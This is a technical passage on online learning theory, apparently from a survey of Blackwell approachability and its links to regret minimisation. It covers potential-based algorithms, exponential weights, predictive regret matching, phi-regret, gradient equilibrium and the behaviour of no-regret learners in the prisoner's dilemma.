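Φ(Rₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(Rₜ) + 2⟨[Rₜ]₊, uₜ₊₁⟩ + ‖uₜ₊₁‖².

The middle term is zero and ‖uₜ₊₁‖² is at most n, so Φ(R_T) ≤ Tn. The square of the largest positive regret is at most Φ(R_T), so the regret is at most √(Tn).

The proof still works if θ has some error. In very large games a player may have to replace R with a learned estimate, and the appendix of *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) bounds the resulting regret. Let G be a bound on ‖uₜ‖². If the estimate is always within ε of R, the middle term adds at most 2ε√G per round and the regret is at most √(GT + 2ε√G·T), which is still of order √T. If the error can grow to εT, the bound becomes √(GT + 2ε√G·T²), and the regret per round need not go to zero.

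### Which direction fields work

Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, asked which rules for choosing θ guarantee approachability. Here θ(a) is the direction the player uses when the average payoff is a, and h is the support function of S. They require θ(a) to have three properties whenever a lies outside S.

1. Continuity: θ(a) varies continuously with a.
2. Integrability: some function P with bounded slope has a gradient equal to θ(a) times a positive, continuous factor. P is the potential.
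3. Separation: ⟨θ(a),a⟩ > h(θ(a)), so the halfspace that the player aims for contains S but not a.

The conditions depend on S but not on the payoff function, so a direction field that satisfies them works in every game where S is approachable.

The proof starts by showing that P is constant on the boundary of S and larger outside. Near the boundary, separation forces the gradient of P to point straight out of S, so P does not change along the boundary. (If S is the slab between two parallel hyperplanes, P can have a different constant on each side.) After subtracting the constant and taking suitable powers, Hart and Mas-Colell obtain a smooth function Q that is zero on S and within a small margin of it. The gradient of Q is still a non-negative multiple of θ(a), and

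⟨∇Q(a),a⟩ − h(∇Q(a)) ≥ Q(a).

The average moves by (uₜ − aₜ₋₁)/t in round t. The oracle keeps the expected value of ⟨∇Q,uₜ⟩ at or below h(∇Q), so to first order the expected change in Q is at most −Q(aₜ₋₁)/t. Multiplying by t gives

t·Q(aₜ) ≤ (t − 1)·Q(aₜ₋₁) + a remainder that tends to zero,

in expectation. Summing over T rounds and dividing by T shows that Q(a_T) goes to zero, and a law of large numbers takes care of the random draws. The margin can be as small as we like, so the average approaches S.

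Hart and Mas-Colell also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. Their example for continuity is a game in which the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's move and 0 otherwise. If θ selects only the action with the largest regret, the player always makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves. This is fictitious play, the rule from the first section that picks the action with the lowest total cost so far, and an opponent who anticipates each move can defeat it. Giving equal probability to every action with positive regret also fails, because this direction jumps whenever a regret changes sign. The opponent can then draw the average regrets towards (0, 1/3).

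The integrability example is more surprising. Let S be the origin of the plane, and let θ(a) be the vector a turned through a small fixed angle. This field is continuous and separates a from S, but it is not the gradient of any potential, because the potential would have to keep rising all the way around a circle. In Hart and Mas-Colell's game, the opponent can keep the expected payoff at right angles to θ, which gives the payoff a small component pointing away from the origin. The average payoff therefore does not converge to the origin. If the angle is just under 6° and payoffs have length at most 1, the average stays at least 0.07 away in the long run.

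To see why separation is needed, consider a player whose two actions always pay 0 and 1 respectively. If θ is constant and puts weight only on the regret for the first action, the condition it imposes is never violated, so the player can choose the first action forever.

Every smooth norm gives a valid direction field, because the distance to S in that norm serves as P. The Euclidean norm gives Blackwell's strategy. For regret, we can use the p-norm of the positive regrets, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers, for any finite p > 1. The player then picks each action with probability proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of its positive regret. With p = 3 and regrets (4, 1, −2), the weights are 16, 1 and 0, so the probabilities are about (0.94, 0.06, 0). As p grows, the rule gets closer to fictitious play, but it keeps its guarantee for every finite p.

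In regret games, separation means that the chosen mix would have earned more on average against the opponent's past moves than the player did. The mix does not have to be the best reply to those moves. The class even includes rules in which a higher regret for an action sometimes leads to a lower probability of playing it.

### Exponential weights

A smooth stand-in for the largest entry of R is

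Φ(R) = (1/η) × ln(e^(ηR₁) + … + e^(ηRₙ)),

with a parameter η > 0. It is never below the largest entry and never exceeds it by more than (ln n)/η. Its gradient has entries e^(ηRᵢ) divided by their sum. These are already probabilities, so the player can use θ itself as the mix. For regrets (4, 1, −2) and η = 0.5, the mix is about (0.79, 0.18, 0.04), which leaves some probability on the action with negative regret.

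Rᵢ is the player's total cost minus the total cost of action i. The player's total cost contributes the same factor to every weight, and this factor cancels when the weights are normalised. That leaves the weights e^(−η × total cost of i), which are those of the exponential weights algorithm.

The last term of the expansion is η/2 times the variance of the entries of uₜ₊₁ under some probability distribution over the actions. These entries lie in an interval of length 1, so the variance is at most 1/4 and the potential rises by at most η/8 per round. It starts at (ln n)/η, and therefore

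Regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

With η = √(8 ln n / T) the right-hand side is √(T ln n / 2).

The player must either know T to set η this way or lower η as the game goes on. Regret matching needs no such parameter. Hart and Mas-Colell help explain this difference by proving that no rule in their class that depends only on the average regrets can ignore the player's own past payoff, as exponential weights does. Exponential weights can do so because its probabilities also depend on the number of rounds played. A player who instead applies the exponential to the average regrets with a fixed multiplier is guaranteed only that regret per round will get close to zero, and how close depends on the multiplier.

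### Why the norm matters

The regret is the largest entry of R, which the maximum norm measures. Euclidean distance also counts the other positive entries. If all n entries equal 1, the regret is 1 but the Euclidean distance from S is √n. The following bounds hold for costs between 0 and 1.

| Potential | Regret bound | Bound for n = 1,000 and T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared positive regrets | √(Tn) | 3,162 |
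| p-norm of positive regrets (p ≥ 2) | √((p − 1)T) × n^(1/p) | 1,414 for p = 3 |
| Exponential | √(T ln n / 2) | 186 |

In the p-norm bound, a larger p makes n^(1/p) smaller but increases the curvature. Setting p = 2 ln n balances the two, so a p-norm rule can also have regret of order √(T log n). Here p is about 13.8 and the bound is 590.

The conversion from no-regret algorithms to approachability also works with other norms if the set of directions changes to match. For the maximum norm and the target of vectors with no positive entry, the directions are the vectors with non-negative entries that add up to at most 1. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, argue that the maximum norm is usually the right distance for regret. With d comparisons, the exponential method over these directions has regret of order √(T log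 d).

But the method stores a weight for each comparison, and d can be enormous. Swap regret compares the player's total cost with what it would have been under a fixed rule for replacing actions, such as playing B whenever the player chose A. With n actions there are nⁿ such rules, or ten billion for n = 10. The regret bound is still good, of order √(Tn log n), but storing and updating that many weights quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

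Dann and colleagues shrink the problem by noting that the regret of a round against any one rule is a fixed linear combination of the same products xᵢfⱼ, where xᵢ is the probability of action i and fⱼ is the loss of action j. The player therefore only needs running totals of these products, an n × n table with 100 entries when n = 10.

To keep the distance unchanged, they define the size of a table as the largest regret it implies against any of the d rules, or 0 if all these regrets are negative. This is a pseudonorm, which, unlike a norm, can be 0 for a nonzero table and can differ between a table and its negative. The new target is the cone of tables that imply no positive regret. The directions are the weighted averages of the d coefficient tables, and the oracle's task reduces to finding a mix that satisfies one linear constraint per cost coordinate.

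Online gradient methods on this smaller set give a regret bound that does not depend on d. The bound holds even for an infinite set of comparisons, such as all rotations and reflections of choices in a ball. Each round takes polynomial time if the player can efficiently compute the regret of a given record of play and check whether a point is in the action set, and if the possible costs are non-negative and include a multiple of each coordinate vector.

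For swap regret this gives a bound of order n√T. Dann and colleagues recover √(Tn log n) by adding a penalty to each direction. The penalty is the negative of the highest entropy among the distributions over rules that produce that direction, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This is hard to compute in general, but for swap regret the distribution with the highest entropy chooses a replacement for each action independently, and the penalty has a simple formula.

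### Potentials and regularisers

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a standard family of no-regret algorithms. In the present notation it picks the θ in a set K that maximises

⟨θ,Rₜ⟩ − φ(θ)/η,

where φ is a convex penalty called the regulariser. Without the penalty this is follow-the-leader. Now define Φ(R) as the maximum value of this expression. The gradient of Φ at Rₜ is the maximising θ, so choosing a regulariser amounts to choosing a potential.

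- If K is the set of mixes and φ(θ) is the sum of θᵢ ln θᵢ, then Φ is the exponential potential and the algorithm is exponential weights. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) extends this case to distributions over infinitely many choices.
- If K is the set of vectors with no negative entries and φ(θ) = ½‖θ‖², then Φ is η/2 times the sum of squared positive regrets, and the maximising θ is η[R]₊. The oracle divides by the sum, so η cancels and the result is regret matching.

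A regulariser always gives a convex potential. Hart and Mas-Colell do not require convexity, so their class of potentials is larger. Shimkin interprets Blackwell's strategy as follow-the-leader with a penalty. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) gives the same interpretation and allows any positive step sizes.

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, proved the equivalence with regret matching and added a companion result for online mirror descent. Mirror descent starts from its previous θ instead of the whole sum of past payoffs. With the squared-length penalty, the update is

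θₜ₊₁ = [θₜ + ηuₜ]₊,

which gives regret matching⁺, a rule that resets negative regrets to zero after every round. Oskari Tammelin had introduced it in 2014 as a heuristic. For example, a regret matching player with regrets (4, 1, −2) won't use the third action until it has made up the deficit of 2. If regret matching⁺ has stored (4, 1, 0) and the next payoff is (−0.2, 0.8, 0.3), the third action immediately gets a probability of 0.05. The √(Tn) bound still holds, because clipping at zero never makes the stored vector longer and never lowers an entry.

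The bounds are a poor guide to which algorithm is fastest in practice. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker-like games, splits a game into its decision points and runs a separate regret minimiser at each. Follow-the-regularised-leader and mirror descent can have a better dependence on n when the player runs them directly on mixes, but according to Farina and colleagues, every milestone in poker AI in the decade before 2020 used regret matching⁺. One possible reason is that it has no step size to tune.

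### Using forecasts

Because regret matching comes from a standard no-regret algorithm, it can also use forecasts. Suppose the player has a forecast m of the next cost vector. The next payoff depends on the next mix, which in turn depends on the forecast. Farina and colleagues avoid this circularity by using the previous mix to compute the forecast payoff v. The player then adds v to the stored regrets before taking positive parts.

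With regrets (4, 1, −2), a previous mix of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and forecast costs (1, 0, 0.5), v is (−0.2, 0.8, 0.3) and the new mix is about (0.68, 0.32, 0). If the forecast is correct, the player's cost is about 0.68, compared with 0.8 under the previous mix.

The predictive versions of both rules inherit the bound for approachability with forecasts, so their regret is at most

√(2(‖u₁ − v₁‖² + … + ‖u_T − v_T‖²)).

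Even with perfect forecasts of the costs, the errors are not exactly zero, because the mix changes between rounds. The errors shrink as the mix settles.

Farina and colleagues tested predictive regret matching⁺ on 18 games, using the previous cost vector as the forecast. After 500 iterations on Battleship and a pursuit game, it was three to six orders of magnitude closer to equilibrium than the older methods. On a poker endgame it did no better than ordinary regret matching⁺ and was slower than a method that discounts old regrets. The average forecast error was about 10⁻³ in poker and 10⁻⁵ in the card game Goofspiel, where the method was up to ten times more accurate than its rivals.

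### Convergence of the current mix

All of these bounds concern totals or averages over the whole game, while recent work studies the player's current mix. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) shows that when the costs never change, regret matching⁺ gets within ε of the best action's cost in about 1/ε rounds. Each halving of the gap takes about twice as many rounds as the one before, so the total is roughly 2 + 4 + … + 1/ε, which is less than 2/ε. A √T regret bound alone would suggest about 1/ε² rounds.

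In a zero-sum game between two learners, the costs change, and the current mixes under regret matching⁺ can cycle forever, even with three actions each. In 2025 Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant in which adding the forecast does not change the length of the stored regret vector. In each round, both players first compute a tentative mix, then use the resulting payoffs to update. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) proves that the current mixes in this variant converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game.

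Their explanation uses the length of the regret vector, which is the square root of the regret matching potential. A payoff of a given size changes the mix less when the regret vector is longer, so the inverse of the length acts as a step size, although the player never sets one. In ordinary regret matching the length can grow like √T. Li and Huang prove that in this variant it rises to a finite limit, so the step size settles at a positive value.

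Near a unique equilibrium, the gap to equilibrium shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round if the limiting step size is small enough relative to the payoffs. Li and Huang could determine the limit numerically in 184 of 216 random games, and the condition held in all 184. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. The rate must depend on the game, because an earlier lower bound rules out a single rate for all games when an algorithm keeps all its past regrets.

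The growth of the potential also measures progress. Close to equilibrium, its increase in each round is within constant factors of the square of the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best replies. Computing this amount in a sequential game requires a slow pass through the whole game. On two small poker games, Li and Huang used the increase in the potential to track this amount between occasional exact checks, and needed 126 and 64 times fewer passes than they would have by checking after every iteration.

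## What the equivalence preserves and what it loses

The 2011 conversions turn an algorithm with regret of order √T into a player whose distance from the target is of order 1/√T. But Dann and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on rate-preserving reductions that the best algorithm for one problem does not always give the best algorithm for the other, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

### Upper bounds transfer, lower bounds do not

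Dann and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its rate, the smallest constant c for which some algorithm keeps the total error to about c√T against every opponent. The total error is the regret in a regret problem, and T times the distance from the target in an approachability problem. A conversion is tight if an algorithm for either problem gives an algorithm for the other with exactly the same total error, so the two rates are equal. It is weak if it only turns algorithms for the new problem into algorithms for the old one, with no larger error. A weak conversion proves that the old problem is no harder than the new one, but the old problem may be much easier.

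The 2011 conversion from approachability to regret is weak. When the target is a cone, the distance formula gives an exact identity:

T × dist(ū,S) = Regret − (⟨f₁,θ₁⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,θ_T⟩).

Here θₜ is the direction that the no-regret algorithm picks and fₜ is minus the payoff. The halfspace oracle keeps every term in the bracket nonnegative, and the proof drops the bracket. The bound therefore does not get tighter when a payoff lands well inside the required halfspace.

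The equivalence also loses the player's control over x in the game, and the identity does not show this loss. A regret guarantee has to hold for every sequence of cost vectors, including those from payoffs u(x,y) in which x is a bad move, so the regret problem lets the adversary choose both x and y.

The diagonal game shows the difference. Suppose the adversary in the regret problem tosses one fair coin for x and another for y each round. No permitted direction has a negative expected cost, but in hindsight any gap between the two totals favours one side of the diagonal, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 0.4√T. In the game itself, the player can counteract the gap and stay within 0.71/T of the diagonal. After 10,000 rounds, the distance is at most 0.00007, while the expected regret per round is at least about 0.004.

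### A game with one extra action

Dann and colleagues' counterexample has a rate of exactly zero. The player has d′ ordinary actions and one extra action, and in each round the opponent gives every action a cost between 0 and 1. The payoff has one coordinate for each ordinary action i:

uᵢ(x,f) = x₁(f₁ − fᵢ) + … + x_d′(f_d′ − fᵢ).

Coordinate i of the payoff vector is how much lower the player's loss would have been if all the weight on ordinary actions had been moved to action i. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry, and the distance to it is the largest entry if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The extra action does not appear in any coordinate, so a player who always chooses it gets the zero vector in every round and is in the target from the first round on.

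After the conversion, the no-regret algorithm picks a direction θ, which is a mix of the d′ coordinates. Suppose the costs it sees come from payoffs in which x is the even mix of the ordinary actions. Coordinate i of the payoff is then f̄ − fᵢ, where f̄ is the average cost of the ordinary actions, and the cost of θ is

θ₁f₁ + … + θ_d′f_d′ − f̄.

Since f̄ is the same for every θ, it cancels in the regret. This leaves prediction with expert advice, the standard problem of mixing d′ actions with losses between 0 and 1. Every algorithm for this problem has worst-case regret of at least order √(T log d′). For d′ = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the exponential weights bound from the previous section is 186, whereas the player in the original game can avoid error entirely.

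How well the converted algorithm plays depends on the oracle. For any direction θ, the halfspace condition allows both the extra action and the mix of ordinary actions with weights θ, which makes ⟨θ,u⟩ exactly zero. If the oracle always returns the extra action, the algorithm receives only zero costs and the player never leaves the target, but if it returns θ, the player has to solve the whole expert problem.

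Because a game with a perfect action could be considered degenerate, Dann and colleagues give a second version with two groups of actions, each with its own regret constraints, and multiply the first group's constraints by a small number ε. A player who stays in the first group faces a real regret problem, with a total error of order ε√(T log d₁). The converted problem still contains the second group's unscaled constraints, and its regret is of order √(T log d₂). Here d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the groups. If they are equal, the two rates differ by a factor of order 1/ε, which grows without bound as ε shrinks.

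Conversion in the opposite direction can be exact. In the vector game for regret from the first section, the largest coordinate of the summed payoff is the regret, so the conversion loses nothing if the player measures distance by the largest coordinate instead of the Euclidean norm.

### Regret against transformed play

To find a regret problem that matches approachability exactly, Dann and colleagues need a broader notion of regret. φ-regret, which Greenwald and Jafari, in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, defined in general form, compares the player with an altered version of the player's own choices. Let Φ be a set of maps φ. The φ-regret is

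max over φ in Φ of [(⟨f₁,x₁⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,x_T⟩) − (⟨f₁,φ(x₁)⟩ + … + ⟨f_T,φ(x_T)⟩)].

Dann and colleagues assume the maps are affine. If Φ contains only constant maps, φ-regret is external regret. If the player mixes actions and the maps are rules for replacing those actions, φ-regret is the swap regret of the previous section.

Swap regret can be large when external regret is zero. Suppose a player chooses A, B and C in turn, and the costs of (A, B, C) in those three rounds are (0.5, 0, 1), (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5). The player's total cost is 1.5, and every fixed action would also have cost 1.5, so the external regret is zero. But playing B in place of A, C in place of B and A in place of C would have cost nothing. If the pattern repeats for 300 rounds, the swap regret is 150.

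The stronger measure matters partly because, as Anagnostides and colleagues recount, if every player in a repeated game has low swap regret, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over combinations of moves in which no player would gain by following a replacement rule of this kind.

Blackwell's theorem shows when a player can keep φ-regret small. The payoff has one coordinate for each φ, equal to ⟨f, x − φ(x)⟩, and the target is again the set of vectors with no positive entry. A direction corresponds to a weighted average of the maps, which is itself an affine map φ. If φ has a fixed point x = φ(x) in the player's decision set K, then playing x makes the inner product zero for every f. The halfspace oracle therefore works by finding fixed points.

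If some φ has no fixed point in K, the vectors x − φ(x) form a compact convex set that does not contain the origin, so a hyperplane separates it from the origin. An opponent who can choose a cost vector in any direction then plays the one perpendicular to this hyperplane in every round, and the φ-regret grows linearly in T.

In 2008 Gordon, Greenwald and Marks built a general algorithm along these lines. An external regret minimiser picks a map φₜ from Φ, and the player chooses a fixed point of φₜ. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and φₜ moves 20% of the weight on A to B and 60% of the weight on B to A. The fixed point is the mix (0.75, 0.25), because a weight of 0.15 then moves in each direction. Picking φₜ is the difficult step, because optimising over the affine maps from a general convex set to itself is intractable. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that, without limits on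 computation, the 2008 method achieves the best possible regret, of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Three classes of regret problem

Dann and colleagues distinguish three classes, each of which contains the one before.

- In external regret minimisation, every φ is constant. The comparison with the best single action in hindsight belongs here.
- In proper φ-regret minimisation, every φ maps K into itself. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. Swap regret is an example.
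- In improper φ-regret minimisation, φ may send points of K to places outside K, where the player could never go, as long as φ has a fixed point in K.

Weighted regret can be made proper by rescaling the costs, although its direct form can compare the player with points outside K. Suppose there are three actions, regret against A counts double, and A stands for the vector (1,0,0). Twice the difference between the costs of x and A equals the difference between the costs of x and 2A − x = (2 − x₁, −x₂, −x₃), which has negative entries unless the player is already playing A. Let W be the largest weight. Multiply all costs by W, and compare x with the point a fraction w/W of the way from x to each action, where w is that action's weight. Every weighted regret stays the same, and the new maps never leave K.

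Dann and colleagues call two regret problems linearly equivalent if invertible linear maps turn one into the other in this way. They allow only linear maps because equivalence would be trivial without some restriction. Anyone who knew good algorithms for two unrelated problems could call the problems equivalent by ignoring one and solving the other directly.

Under this definition, a problem is equivalent to external regret exactly when each φ has only one fixed point, even when extended to the affine hull of K, and any two of the maps differ by a constant. Swap regret fails the second condition, as does weighted external regret unless all the weights are equal.

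Some improper problems are not equivalent to any proper one. In one of Dann and colleagues' examples the player picks a mix of three actions, the opponent picks three costs, and the payoff is

(x₂f₁ − x₁f₂, x₁f₃ − x₃f₁, x₃f₂ − x₂f₃).

The target is again the set of vectors with no positive entry. It is approachable because a player who knew the costs could make the payoff zero by choosing x proportional to them, or any x if they are all zero. Interpreted as φ-regret, the first coordinate compares x with (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₃), which has a negative entry whenever x₂ is larger than x₁.

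Proper maps keep the total probability at 1, so if a linear change of the costs could make all three maps proper, some nonzero vector v would satisfy ⟨v,φ(x)⟩ = ⟨v,x⟩ for every x and all three maps. The first map requires v₁x₂ = v₂x₁ for every mix, so v₁ and v₂ are zero. The second map then requires v₃x₁ = 0, so v₃ is also zero, and no such v exists. The existence of such a v is necessary but not sufficient for a problem to be equivalent to a proper one, and Dann and colleagues found a further irreducible example by computer search. If the decision set and Φ are polytopes given by explicit lists of corners, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a problem is equivalent to a proper one.

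### An exact conversion

Every approachability problem converts tightly into an improper φ-regret problem. Dann and colleagues first describe the target by a set V of real-valued functions v(x,y), such that the total error is

max over v in V of [v(x₁,y₁) + … + v(x_T,y_T)].

This works for any norm and any closed convex target. For Euclidean distance, the functions are ⟨θ,u(x,y)⟩ − h(θ), one for each unit vector θ, as in Shimkin's formula. V also contains their weighted averages.

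The new problem asks the player to submit a function v′ from V in addition to the move x. Formally, the choice is the table of products of the coefficients of v′ with the coordinates of x. The cost of this choice is −v′(x,y), which is linear in the table. For each v in V, let φ_v replace v′ by v′ + v and leave x alone. The altered choice costs −v′(x,y) − v(x,y), so the regret of one round against φ_v is

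−v′(x,y) − [−v′(x,y) − v(x,y)] = v(x,y).

The submitted function v′ cancels. Summing over rounds and taking the largest value over V shows that the total error of the approachability problem equals the φ-regret. The proof contains no inequality, so the conversion loses nothing. If an algorithm for the new problem returns a weighted average of several tables, the player plays the same weighted average of the moves. The identity still holds because every v is affine in x.

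The map φ_v has a fixed point only when v is zero, since otherwise v′ + v differs from v′. This does not meet Dann and colleagues' own definition of an improper problem, but that does not matter, because a player only needs, for each v, a move x with v(x,y) ≤ 0 for every y, and the halfspace condition supplies one. The argument that fixed points are necessary also assumes that costs can point in any direction, which is not true here.

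This conversion mostly restates approachability problems as regret problems. It doesn't make them easier to solve, but it shows which regret problems they are equivalent to. The 2011 equivalence still determines whether a player can succeed at all. But a lower bound for the regret problem does not give a lower bound for the original game, so the best rate for a particular game can't be looked up in the literature on external regret. Some approachability problems also can't be converted to proper φ-regret problems by a linear change of variables, though a nonlinear conversion might work.

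### Gradient equilibrium

Gradient equilibrium is further from regret than any of these variants, because its definition does not involve a comparison with other decisions. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, consider decisions zₜ in d-dimensional space and loss functions with gradients gₜ. The sequence is in gradient equilibrium if

‖g₁(z₁) + … + g_T(z_T)‖ / T → 0.

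Equilibrium requires only that the gradients average to zero, whereas a minimum in ordinary optimisation is a point where the gradient is zero. With the squared loss ½(z − y)², the gradient is z − y, so equilibrium means that the average forecast z equals the average outcome y. With the 90% quantile loss, it means that the outcome falls below the forecast 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply the idea to Elo ratings, where equilibrium makes each competitor's predicted win rate match the actual one in the long run.

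Low regret doesn't guarantee that the average forecast matches the average outcome. Suppose the outcomes are −1, −1, 2, repeating, and a forecaster predicts −1, −1 and about 4.45. The squared errors are 0, 0 and about 6. Always predicting the mean, 0, gives squared errors of 1, 1 and 4, the same total, so the regret is zero. But the average forecast is 0.82 too high. Regret can also be high when the gradients cancel. If the loss is |z| in every round, alternating between 1 and −1 makes the gradients cancel but gives a loss 1 higher per round than staying at 0 would.

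Gradient descent with a constant step size η reaches gradient equilibrium under mild conditions. Each step subtracts η times the gradient, so after T rounds the average gradient is

(z₁ − z_{T+1}) / (ηT),

and it vanishes as long as the decisions grow more slowly than T. A sufficient condition is that the gradients are bounded by some L and restorative, which means that ⟨z,g(z)⟩ ≥ 0 whenever z is at least some distance h from the origin. A gradient step from far away then never has a component pointing further out. The losses |z − y| with y between −10 and 10 are restorative with h = 10, whereas a linear loss never is.

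In this one-dimensional example, with η = 1 and a start at 0, the decision stays within 11 of the origin, so the average gradient has magnitude at most 11/T. In several dimensions the gradients can be perpendicular to the decision, and its distance from the origin can then grow like √T. The general bound on the norm of the average gradient is √(L²/T + 2Lh/(ηT)), or about 0.046 for L = 1, h = 10, η = 1 and T = 10,000.

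### Gradient equilibrium as approachability

Lee and colleagues turn a gradient equilibrium problem into a game in which the player chooses z, the opponent chooses the gradient function g, and the payoff is −g(z). The target set contains only the origin, so the distance from the average payoff to the target equals the norm of the average gradient.

Given a direction θ, the safe action is the point at distance h from the origin in that direction, because a restorative gradient there satisfies ⟨θ,−g(z)⟩ ≤ 0. If the player doesn't know h, Lee and colleagues use a distance α(t) that grows with the round number t, so the oracle can be wrong only while α(t) is below h. Blackwell's strategy tolerates m wrong answers, but its bound grows by a factor of √(1 + 2m). For h = 1,000, α(t) = t allows up to 1,000 errors and a factor of about 45, while α(t) = 2ᵗ allows up to 10 errors and a factor of about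 4.6. However, the bound doesn't account for the size of the decisions, and a forecast of 2¹⁰⁰ in round 100 is unlikely to be useful.

Gradient descent with a constant step size η, started from the origin, makes the same choices as Blackwell's strategy up to scale. Blackwell's direction is the average of the past payoffs, which here are negative gradients, and multiplying it by η(t − 1) gives the point that gradient descent reaches.

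The halfspace condition is also necessary and sufficient for achieving gradient equilibrium, whereas restorativity is sufficient but not necessary. Lee and colleagues note that the response condition, which requires that every g have a point z with g(z) = 0, does not replace the halfspace condition. The payoffs need not be affine in z, so the minimax theorem linking the two conditions can fail.

### Approachability as gradient equilibrium

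For the other direction, suppose S is a cone, after lifting if necessary, and no payoff is longer than L. The gradient equilibrium algorithm can return any point zₜ in the space. Lee and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Project zₜ onto the polar cone S° to get the direction θₜ, and play the oracle's action for it.
2. Observe the payoff uₜ. If zₜ was outside S°, let nₜ be a vector of length 2‖uₜ‖ that points from θₜ to zₜ. Otherwise let nₜ = 0.
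3. Give the algorithm nₜ − uₜ as the gradient at zₜ.

The added vector nₜ makes the gradient restorative with h = 0. It also lies in S, because subtracting from a point its projection onto the polar of a closed convex cone leaves a vector in the cone. The average of the nₜ is therefore in S, so the distance from the average payoff to S is at most the size of the average of nₜ − uₜ. The algorithm drives this bound to zero.

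The gradients here have length at most 3L, so gradient descent gives a distance of at most 3L/√T, compared with 2L/√T for Blackwell's strategy. More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that the conversions worsen the error rate by at most a constant factor.

This result does not conflict with the one by Dann and colleagues. Lee and colleagues measure an algorithm by its worst error over all problems with the same L, h and T, whereas Dann and colleagues study the best possible error in one particular game. A conversion can preserve the worst-case error over a large class of problems and still turn an easy problem in that class into a hard one.

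Chaining the conversions also turns refined regret guarantees into guarantees for gradient equilibrium. If the player has a forecast mₜ of each gradient, the average gradient is of order √(‖g₁ − m₁‖² + … + ‖g_T − m_T‖²)/T, plus a term of order 1/T for the early rounds in which the oracle may fail. Another algorithm bounds the average gradient over every stretch of rounds at once. For a stretch of n rounds ending in round t, the bound is of order L√(log t)/√n, plus a term of order 1/n. For a forecaster with quantile losses, this means coverage is about right over any long enough stretch, so a year of forecasts that are too low cannot compensate for a year of forecasts that are too high.

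## How regret minimisers behave when interests partly agree

In many repeated games, both sides could do better by cooperating, and researchers disagree about how well regret minimisers suit such games. Tran-Thanh (2024), in the slides *Learning against No-Regret Learners*, sums up a system of such agents as "Selfish behaviour + learning ability". By contrast, Marks (2008), in the thesis *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, argues that no-regret algorithms do well in both competitive and cooperative situations because they take opportunities to cooperate without becoming open to exploitation.

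In Blackwell's theorem, the payoff vector and target set can describe anything, including the other player's payoff, so the theorem alone does not determine how players behave when their interests partly agree. Regret minimisation is one choice of payoff vector and target set, in which the vector lists only the player's own regrets. The player therefore ignores everyone else's payoff and treats the opponent's moves as fixed, and each of these restrictions causes a different kind of failure.

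### Two no-regret players in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The player's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

These are gains, so regret is now the total payoff of the best fixed action minus the player's own total.

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. Each cooperative move therefore adds at least 1 to the player's regret against always defecting, so a player with regret R cooperates in at most R rounds. Since the payoffs span a range of 5, the exponential weights bound on regret over T rounds is 5√(T ln 2 / 2), or about 2.94√T. Over 10,000 rounds, a player using exponential weights cooperates at most 294 times on average, whatever the other player does.

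If both players use exponential weights, each averages between 0.97 and 1.12 per round, whereas two players who always cooperate would each average 3. Requiring low swap regret would change nothing, because the only swap that helps is from cooperation to defection, and with two actions the gain from that swap equals the external regret against defection.

The result depends on the payoffs the algorithm receives. Suppose each player counts the sum of both payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating then earns 1 more than defecting against a cooperator and 3 more against a defector, so the same algorithm cooperates in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Against an ordinary no-regret player, who defects almost all the time, it earns its owner close to 0 per round.

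A friendlier opponent does not help by itself either. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026) treats Blackwell's guarantee as too pessimistic for opponents who follow a structured or cooperative pattern, and looks for strategies that take advantage of the pattern. But a player who always chooses the most profitable response to the opponent's action will defect against a partner who cooperates in every round, earning 5 each time.

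### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A general result lies behind the prisoner's dilemma calculation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) state that when every player's external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that no player would gain, on average, by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others kept following the distribution. If we take the record of T rounds as the distribution, a player's gain from the best such commitment equals their regret per round, which goes to zero.

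Marks uses a moderator to explain how a coarse correlated equilibrium differs from a correlated equilibrium. The moderator draws a combination of moves and privately suggests to each player their part of it. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the suggestion after seeing it, whereas a coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deciding to depart before seeing it.

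For example, take a zero-sum game in which the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left, middle or right. Left and middle always give both players 0. Against right, the row player loses 1 with top and wins 2 with bottom. Suppose the moderator draws (top, left) or (bottom, middle) with equal probability. A column player who committed to right would win 1 half the time and lose 2 half the time, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a column player told "left" knows that the row player will choose top and would win 1 by switching to right, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

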